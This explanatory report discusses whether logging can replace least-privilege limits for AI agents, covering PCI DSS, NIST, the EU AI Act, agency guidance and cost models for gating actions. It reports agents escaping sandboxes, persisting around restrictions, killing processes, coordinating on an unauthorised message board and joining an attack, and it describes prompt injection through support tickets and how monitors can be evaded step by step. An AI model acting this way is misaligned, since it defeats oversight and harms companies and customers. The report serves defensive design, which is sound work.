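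In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to the long-running model that had escaped its sandbox to post its contest results. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's controls had mostly judged single actions, and it found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence produced an outcome nobody would have approved.

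Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs and let users inspect its work more closely. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops. If the model appears to be getting round a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm then delays the run and takes some of the user's attention, but doesn't end the run.

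OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. In one miss, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine. That command timed out before taking effect, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI published no catch rate or false alarm rate. It said the first version was deliberately cautious and that it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

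Monitoring a trajectory as it unfolds also costs more than reading it once at the end. In the earlier 50-step run, a monitor that reread everything after each step would process about 2.55 million tokens, which costs $2.55 at $1 per million, compared with 10 cents for a single reading. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap. Reading after every tenth step costs about 30 cents, but the agent can take up to ten actions between readings. If the agent keeps acting while the monitor reads, the monitor is only reviewing actions after the fact, though quickly. To stop an action before it happens, the monitor has to hold back the next action until it has finished reading.

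After the break-ins, Anthropic also moved beyond sampled review. In August 2026, it announced a classifier that monitors tests in real time for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In its higher-risk training environments, Anthropic installed a similar classifier, modified so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

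Anthropic later reported that the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins. It had built them in response to those incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar attacks. Ending the task is a harsher response than OpenAI's pause. It suits a test that Anthropic can run again, but if an operations agent stops halfway through 400 refunds, someone has to work out which customers have already been refunded.

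## Do security standards and laws accept logging as a substitute?

A company that gives an agent broad access may have to justify the decision to its bank, its auditors or a regulator. The payment card industry has a detailed formal test for replacing one safeguard with another. The test applies to the operations agent if the payment database contains customers' card numbers.

### The payment card industry's test

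PCI SSC, a council founded by the major card brands, publishes the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Companies that handle card data have to follow it mainly under their contracts with banks and card brands, rather than by law. Version 4.0.1 was still current in July 2026, when the council published *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026).

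Requirement 7.2.5 limits each account that software uses to the "least privileges necessary for the operability of the system or application", because an attacker who takes over the account gets all of its access. This rule became mandatory after 31 March 2025.

PCI DSS does not require separate permissions for every task. It uses role access, basing people's access on their job and function, and an agent whose job includes refunds may hold permission to issue them. The company needs an exception only if it wants to give the agent more access than its job requires. Suppose it gives the operations agent administrator access to the whole payment database, including card numbers, although the agent needs only order numbers, amounts and dates to find duplicate payments. In return, the company offers to log everything the agent does and review the log daily.

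Before the company can propose a compensating control, it has to document a legitimate technical or business constraint that prevents it from meeting the requirement. In *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two of the council's managers, state that business convenience is not a constraint and poor planning is not a valid reason. Saving the effort of working out permissions would probably count as convenience. The difficulty of predicting what an agent will need is a better reason, but the company can withhold the card numbers without predicting much. It would have a real constraint if its database were so old that it offered only one account, with full access. According to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, companies often use compensating controls for old systems they cannot update.

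If the company does have such a database, its proposal must satisfy six criteria. The table combines the third and fourth because the fourth explains how to apply the third.

| Criterion | Full logging with daily review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement | The agent can still read and change everything in the database | Fails |
| 2. Gives a similar level of defence | A reviewer may discover a theft or deletion a day later | Fails |
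| 3 and 4. Goes beyond what PCI DSS already requires for the same item | The company already has to log access to this database and review the log daily | Fails, except for any extra content or faster review |
| 5. Addresses the additional risk | The log helps investigators but doesn't limit what a hijacked agent can take | Fails |
| 6. Works now and in future, not retroactively | The company can keep the log and the reviews going | Can pass |

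The proposal adds little under the third criterion because PCI DSS already requires most of the log. Every system that handles card data must log each person's access to the data and everything administrators do. Each entry must identify the user, the type of event, the time, the outcome, where the event originated and what it affected. The company must also protect the logs from alteration and review them at least once a day. None of this can count as compensation, because the company would have to do it even if the agent's permissions were narrow.

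Reasoning traces and complete tool results go beyond the mandatory fields. A system that identifies suspicious activity across the company's systems as it happens would too, because PCI DSS requires one only of companies singled out for extra checks. But the company would also have to show that these additions offset the risk of the excess access. In an example from PCI DSS, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted cannot compensate with longer passwords or a limit on login attempts, because neither stops someone from intercepting a password. Similarly, a reasoning trace doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database in nine seconds.

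### What would pass

PCI DSS also describes how monitoring could be acceptable in combination with two restrictions. If a company cannot fix a vulnerability because the vendor has not released an update, it could separate the affected part of its network, allow connections only from the devices that need them, and monitor all traffic to the vulnerable point.

The company with the old database could follow this example:

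1. It puts a gateway between the agent and the database. The gateway accepts only certain kinds of query and removes card numbers from the results.
2. The gateway limits how many rows the agent can change in one run, and holds larger changes until a person approves them.
3. A monitor examines the queries as they arrive and can cut the connection.
4. The company keeps the full log where the agent cannot edit it, and regularly tests the arrangement with planted cases.

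This setup would have a good chance of passing, although an assessor makes the decision and has to review it every year. But the gateway now withholds the permissions that the database could not, so the company has restored least privilege. The log helps show that the restriction works.

PCI DSS also offers a customized approach, which does not require a constraint. PCI SSC explained in June 2026 that this approach is for organisations that choose to meet a requirement's objective by their own method and have the staff to design, test and maintain it. A company that simply prefers logging still could not use it to meet requirement 7.2.5, because the stated objective is that software accounts have only the access they need, and even a complete log cannot achieve that.

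PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, which are guidance and not requirements, state that companies must follow any applicable PCI SSC standards when they deploy AI systems. They recommend both least privilege and logging that is detailed enough, where possible, to audit the agent's prompts and reasoning. They also advise companies to plan for an agent that acts as a malicious insider, and to name a person responsible for the agent's actions.

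### NIST's separate controls

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies' information systems and voluntary for most other organisations. Its access control family includes least privilege (AC-6), which applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits an agent. A separate family, audit and accountability, covers which events to log and how to protect and review the records. An organisation that applies both families must limit an agent's permissions as well as log its actions.

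An addition to the least-privilege control requires organisations to log the use of privileged functions, such as changing other users' permissions. Logging therefore covers the powerful access that remains after an organisation has removed the access it doesn't need.

A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists the controls that agencies start from, depending on how much harm a failure would cause. Logging and log review are on the lists for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but AC-6, the least-privilege control, is only on the moderate and high lists. An agency can therefore start a low-impact system with logging and no formal least-privilege control, though it still has to enforce whatever access rules it has set. This is the closest the catalogue comes to the argument for broad access, and it depends on the likely harm being limited, whatever the quality of the log. An agency would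 be unlikely to classify a live payment database as low-impact.

NIST's 2026 work on agents consists mostly of questions and plans. In a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth and colleagues asked industry about least privilege and tamper-proof logging as two separate problems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe other NIST projects in the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards and requested information on agent security. NIST also plans a series of reports on securing AI systems, which will adapt the SP 800-53 controls and continue its work on risks from several agents interacting.

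Some of the companies that replied to the request want fewer human approvals. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, warned about approval fatigue. A company can ask for approval less often without widening the agent's permissions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. An agent that fixes double charges is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if it also decided which customers may buy on credit.

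High-risk systems have to meet three relevant sets of duties:

- **Record-keeping.** Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- **Log retention.** Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws can set a different period.
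- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand and monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The six-month minimum may be too short for some investigations. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

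These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed amendments that postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A company that deploys a high-risk agent in December 2026 therefore has a year or more before the duties take effect, though other laws may already require records or restrict the agent's access to data.

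The EU AI Act doesn't let logging replace human oversight. High-risk systems must have both logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider could design it around people who follow the log as the agent works and can stop it. A log that people open only after a complaint would not be enough, because they would see it too late to intervene.

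The Act is more explicit about logs than about permissions, as neither article requires a company to limit what an agent can access. Bengio and colleagues write that least privilege is "not yet an enforceable regulation" for agents, although they find that governments' frameworks increasingly treat it as a baseline. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, comes closer to requiring least privilege for personal data. By default, companies must process only the data necessary for each purpose, and this duty also covers how accessible the data is. Giving an agent unnecessary access to every customer's purchase history could put a company in breach, even if the company logs everything the agent does.

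### What agencies and industry bodies advise

The firmest advice comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which six national cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in May. The guidance is not binding. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It recommends combining least privilege, comprehensive logs and human approval of high-impact actions. It also says that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

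In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The log shows a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, so the organisation is slow to notice. In another scenario, someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it can write to the whole file system. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

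The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the operations agent, since it handles customers' data and money. The agencies write partly for defence and critical infrastructure, so their advice is understandable, but an ordinary company may reasonably decide that some sensitive tasks are worth the risk. It then has more reason to restrict those tasks, because a mistake would do more harm.

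OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, also favours checks before an agent acts. According to Bengio and colleagues, its guide to threats against agents recommends checking each tool's access before it runs, limiting how often the agent can call tools, and detecting attempts to get round the limits. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents also recommends setting a fixed limit on how much damage can spread from a failure, and checking every sensitive tool call against a written rule.

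The companion report to the Singapore Consensus lists least privilege, auditability and human oversight as separate principles among its ten for managing agents' risks. Bengio and colleagues found support for least privilege in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China. China's industry ministry recommended that agents not use administrator privileges at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes a similar division, arguing that people should be able to trace every consequential action to the person who authorised it, limit the action to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. A log helps people trace and contest an action, but it does not limit the action to what was delegated.

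### Where monitoring can earn wider access

Several of these documents do let a company loosen its controls as evidence about an agent accumulates. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access and autonomy at each phase and continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access. The company might first let the operations agent read tickets and payments, then let it issue refunds of up to $100 after a few months without serious errors. The log would supply much of the evidence for that decision, but the company would still start with narrow limits, as in Silverlock's design.

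Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to human approval, which a company can relax once an agent has proved reliable. They count reviewing actions in batches as human oversight if the choice of method reflects how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. They also describe a proposal by OpenAI to give users a ledger of the agent's actions, so that users can audit its work without the delay of approving each step. The ledger would replace a preventive check for some actions, but under the same OpenAI document the agent could not take certain actions at all and would need explicit approval for others.

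Cloud providers use logs to adjust permissions too. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends comparing an agent's permissions with its recorded activity and removing those it hasn't used. People should check the results, since an unused permission may be needed for upcoming work. AWS accepts that some agents will have broad permissions and recommends reviewing those agents more often, but the extra reviews are meant to find and remove excess access rather than justify keeping it.

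The payment card council, PCI SSC, allows one kind of action without prior approval in its *AI Principles*. During an attack, a company may trust an AI system to isolate a machine or slow network traffic, because these actions leave the system in a safer state and waiting could be worse. The council still asks what permissions the agent would need and how someone might misuse them. For example, an attacker who faked the signs of an attack might trick the agent into shutting down the company's own service.

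## For which actions is logging enough, and which need a check first?

Several of the standards and agencies let a company loosen its controls over some of an agent's actions, but the company must decide which ones. For each kind of action, it can compare the harm that a check beforehand would prevent with the burden the check would add.

### Comparing the costs

For one kind of action, such as issuing a refund, let

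- *f* be the chance that the action is harmful,
- *H* the loss from a harmful action that later review could not repair,
- *R* the share of harmful actions that a gate stops,
- *c* the cost of one check,
- *b* the share of harmless actions that the gate wrongly blocks, and
- *B* the cost of stopping a harmless action, such as a delay or a person's time to do the job instead.

The expected cost per action is then

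log only: f × H

gate: f × (1 − R) × H + c + b × B

withhold: B

(*B* arises only for harmless actions, but nearly all actions are harmless.) Subtracting the gate's cost from the cost of logging shows that a gate pays when

f × R × H > c + b × B.

Withholding costs nothing if the agent never needs the permission, because *B* is then zero.

The figures in the next three cases are invented. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and a gate stops 90% of harmful actions. Each check costs one cent, and the gate wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, at a cost of $5 per wrong block. In the first case, a single call to the refund tool can pay 400 customers $50 each. If the company owed them nothing and recovers none of the money, *H* is $20,000. The gate prevents an average loss of $1.80 per call and costs $0.11. The second case is reading an internal page, with *H* at $10. The gate still costs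 $0.11 but prevents an average loss of only $0.0009. The third case is reading card numbers. The job never requires this, and a leak would cost the company $500,000.

| Permission | Log only | Gate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 400 customers in one call | $2.00 | $0.31 | $5.00 |
| Read an internal page | $0.001 | $0.11 | $5.00 |
| Read card numbers | $50.00 | $5.01 | $0 |

A company will rarely know *f* accurately, but a rough guess is often enough. A gate on the refund is worthwhile if at least one call in 164,000 is harmful, whereas a gate on the page would be worthwhile only if more than one reading in 82 were harmful. With the other figures fixed, a gate is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about $1,200.

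The assumed error rates are fairly realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox. The model denied 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent went too far, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If *b* is 0.9% instead of 2%, the cost of the gate halves and the gate becomes worthwhile above about $600.

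Wrong blocks also usually do little harm. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that a wrong refusal is recoverable, whereas nobody may notice a harmful action that goes through. Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time it was denied an action. But *B* can be large when waiting does damage. If a fault is charging more customers twice every minute, the operations agent should be able to pause billing at once. For urgent actions like this, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that an accountable person authorise a class of actions in advance and audit them afterwards, as long as the company can reverse them soon enough. The agent should not be able to take urgent actions that the company can't reverse in time.

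Human approval costs much more than an automatic check. At $60 an hour, two minutes of a person's time costs $2, slightly more than the $1.80 that the gate on the refund saves. But refunding 400 customers at once is unusual and may well be riskier than the average call. If one such refund in 1,000 were harmful, a person who caught 90% of the harmful ones would save an average of $18 per call.

The rule treats each action separately, although one mistake can lead to others. If the agent deletes valid payments and then uses the remaining records to calculate refunds, the refunds will be wrong too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simpler model, in which review catches every error and never blocks harmless work. If an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

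T(a) = r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

where *r* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action (f × H above), and *β* measures how strongly errors build on one another. If *β* is zero, the company should review everything when *h* exceeds *r* and nothing otherwise. If errors do build up and *h* is below *r*, the cheapest unreviewed share is (r − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. In the published examples, an agent whose expected harm is about a third of the review cost should have about a fifth of its actions reviewed. At 0.8 of the review cost, it should have almost all of them reviewed.

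The model doesn't determine which fifth to review. A company could put its checks where later work depends on earlier results, such as after the agent cleans up the payment records and before it calculates refunds.

### Sorting the operations agent's permissions

An agent stuck in a loop can empty the account with $50 refunds, even though each one seems too small to need a gate (by the rule, a gate would prevent an average loss of less than half a cent). OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. Without a limit on total refunds, the agent could pay out everything in the account.

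The guide recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends extra approval for deletions, exports and permission changes. The table applies the cost rule and this advice to the operations agent. A gate can be a person or a fixed rule that costs almost nothing to run.

| Permission | Treatment | Reason |
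|---|---|---|
| Search tickets, read internal documents and look up the payments of customers who complained | Log only | Reading changes nothing, and gates cover the ways of sending the data out |
| Edit billing code that is not in use | Log only | The version history can restore the old code |
| Pause billing | Log only | Staff can restart it, and waiting would let the double charges continue |
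| Put new billing code into use | Gate: automated tests, then a person | A fault could affect every customer |
| Change or delete payments in the live database | Gate: a trial on a copy, then a person | Other people's work soon depends on the changed records |
| Refund up to $100 to a customer named in the tickets | Gate: a fixed rule with a daily total | Each refund is small, but a loop could empty the account |
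| Make larger refunds or refund many customers at once | Gate: a person | The company may not get the money back |
| Send a standard message to the address on a customer's account | Gate: a fixed rule | Nobody can recall an email, but fixed wording limits what it can reveal |
| Send other text or files outside the company | Gate: a person | The text could contain anything the agent has read |
| Export customer records in bulk | Withhold | The job concerns a few customers, and nobody can recall a copy |
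| Open any web address | Withhold | The agent can leak data through the address it requests |
| Read card numbers | Withhold | The job doesn't require them |
| Delete the whole database or its backups | Withhold | The job never requires it, and the company might not survive it |
| Change its own permissions, gates or log | Withhold | This would remove the other protections |

Software can apply such a table in the order that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, first refusing forbidden actions, then allowing low-risk ones, and finally referring the rest to a person. The categories reflect how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. The software will block safe actions if the categories are too broad, and someone will have to keep revising them if they are too narrow. A company could start with a table of this size and split a row when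 the software blocks too much legitimate work.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

A company can estimate how often its agent makes mistakes by reviewing past runs, but those runs are little help in predicting attacks. An outsider who plants instructions in a support ticket can choose wording likely to get past the gate, and send it when the agent is likely to have the permission the attacker wants. Even after a year without an attack, *f* may be high on the day one arrives.

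The attacker can also keep trying. If each of ten planted tickets has an independent 10% chance of getting past the gate, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. Refusals may help the attacker learn what to change. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until the refused requests look like routine work, which might persuade someone at the company to widen the agent's permissions.

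The company should therefore assume that any action an outsider can influence will be attacked, and ask how much it would lose if the gate failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats exposure to attackers as a separate criterion, alongside an action's consequences, reversibility, urgency and how well an independent check can verify it. Anyone can write a support ticket, so the operations agent's refunds, emails and database changes are all exposed. A daily refund limit of $5,000 caps how much an attacker can gain from refunds that day, no matter how often they try or how well they write the ticket.

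### When reading and sending combine

A customer list does little harm while it stays inside the company, but it can do great harm if the agent can also email strangers. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system separately and still be able to carry out a damaging sequence of actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, identifies limiting combined permissions as one of two main unresolved problems.

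Checking what an agent sends is usually cheaper than checking what it reads. If a run reads 30 records and sends one email, and each check costs $0.11, checking every read costs $3.30 and checking the email costs $0.11. But OpenAI points out that approving each email does not prevent disclosure by another permitted route.

Waghmare and Sufi tested software that tracks this combination. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible and requires approval, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The software would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under a simpler policy that distinguished only between reading and writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required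 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simpler policy.

All 11 extra attacks count only if a web page request is treated as a possible way to send data. The runs came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the test has the same limits as Shavit's replay. Tracking the combination added very few approvals, but both policies required approval for more than a fifth of the tool calls in harmless runs. The test used an empty list of approved destinations, so a company that listed its usual ones might need fewer approvals.

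### When copies fail together

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the company may issue a thousand wrong refunds in one morning. Even if the average loss per action over several years matches the rule's estimate, the company has to pay for all those errors at once.

Agents can also influence one another, which a company would miss if it estimated its risk from one isolated agent. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the July attack on Hugging Face. The investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

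The gate may fail along with the agents, especially if it runs on a similar model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = share of the agent's own errors that the gate misses / share of independently planted errors that it misses.

A ratio of 1 means the gate catches the agent's errors as often as planted ones. If it misses 10% of planted errors but 60% of the agent's own, the ratio is 6, and the gate stops only 40% of the agent's errors, not the 90% expected from the planted cases. The company should measure the ratio again whenever it changes either model. It can also use fixed limits, which don't share a model's blind spots. For example, a daily cap on total refunds across all copies of the agent would limit the damage from a mistake they all make.

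### When a loss is too large to average

The rule compares averages, which is reasonable for losses that a company can absorb many times. It can be wrong for a loss that would bankrupt the company. Suppose the operations agent has administrator access, and each tool call has a one in 100 million chance of causing an unrecoverable $10 million loss. A gate that stops 90% of such calls prevents an average loss of $0.09 per call and costs $0.11, so under the rule logging alone is enough. But at 2,000 runs a week with 40 calls each, the agent makes about 4 million calls in a 50-week year. Without the gate, the company then has about a 4% chance of bankruptcy each year.

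*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss and the probability of a serious loss are both below set limits, and proceeding is no worse than holding back. If the company accepts at most a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy per year, even the gate is inadequate, because it leaves a chance of about 0.4%. Nobody could reliably measure a risk of one in 100 million anyway, so the company should withhold administrator access.

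### Who favours which arrangement

No company, agency or researcher with a published position on agents appears to defend relying on logging alone. The Norwegian hospitals that used their logs to justify wide access came close, but that access was for staff, not agents. Nian and colleagues make a strong case for logs, arguing that nobody can hold an agent system accountable without a trustworthy record. But they don't think observing an agent is enough, and they want software to check actions before they run. They also argue against relying on blocking instead of logs, because allowed actions still need a record, as do people's decisions to override a block.

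OpenAI's position is the closest to wide access with strong monitoring. Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have "the same level of permissions as employees", but wrote in April 2026 that this was not yet possible, though it might be as soon as late 2026. Their best argument is that strict limits can make people less safe. For example, a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything. With an automatic reviewer, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

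Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that OpenAI also uses a model to review its internal coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session and refer suspicious cases to people. Monitoring can also be fast. Goli reports that when an agent misbehaved in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system and staff contained the incident within an hour.

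But these examples don't show that monitoring is enough without restrictions. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the automatic reviewer checks actions before they cross its boundary. Detection can also take much longer than an hour. According to Goli, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but nobody notified the agency responsible until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI's August guide still recommended limiting agents to the access their tasks require.

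The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) ACSC and its partner agencies take the strictest view of access. In August, ASD (2026) gave individuals similar advice, warning that agents may find loopholes that achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intent. The best argument for strict least privilege is that a withheld permission protects the company even if its estimates of *f* and *R* are badly wrong.

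People may abandon strict limits when the work changes. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent permission to read, then wants it to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended. Strict least privilege therefore needs an easy way to add narrow permissions, or people will add broad ones.

Silverlock and Microsoft both favour temporary permissions. In Microsoft's version, the agent has a minimal role most of the time, receives extra permissions for a particular job, and loses them automatically when the job ends. Silverlock argues that the less an agent can do, the less anyone has to judge. Temporary permissions also limit what an attacker can do with planted instructions, since only the current task's permissions are available.

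Someone still has to predict what each task needs, which Noyan's model often got wrong. An agent that serves several people can also leak data even when each task has suitable permissions. Suppose Alice may see the company's revenue but Bob may not. The agent could learn the figure while working for Alice and then include it in an answer to Bob. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved. A company can keep each person's work separate, but the agent loses much of the shared context that makes it useful to a team.

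Layered access controls combine fixed limits, automatic judgement and human approval. Valente and Zalewski describe a scenario in which an agent that may read sales reports requests a highly confidential planning document. Both the agent and its user have valid credentials, so an older access check would allow the request. A model detects that the user handles financial services accounts in one region and has no assignment that requires the document. The system then prompts the user to confirm the request and the document's owners to approve it. Google reports in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse.

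Layered checks work well together because they do different jobs. A fixed limit can stop the agent from refunding more than $5,000 a day, while a model can judge whether a particular refund matches the customer's complaint. OpenAI's guide warns against relying only on a model's advice to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

An extra layer can also weaken the one before it. In the refund example, the automatic gate flags 90% of harmful refunds and 2% of harmless ones, so about one flagged refund in 220 is harmful. If the company has a person decide on flagged refunds instead of refusing them all, each review costs $2 and saves the $5 cost of a wrong block. But approving every flagged refund would lose about $90 per refund on average, so the person would have to catch about 97% of the harmful ones for the company to save money. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that.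 An approver who sees a list of the 400 customers, showing that none of them has a duplicate payment, should do much better, but the company should test this with planted cases before it lets anyone release refunds the gate has stopped.
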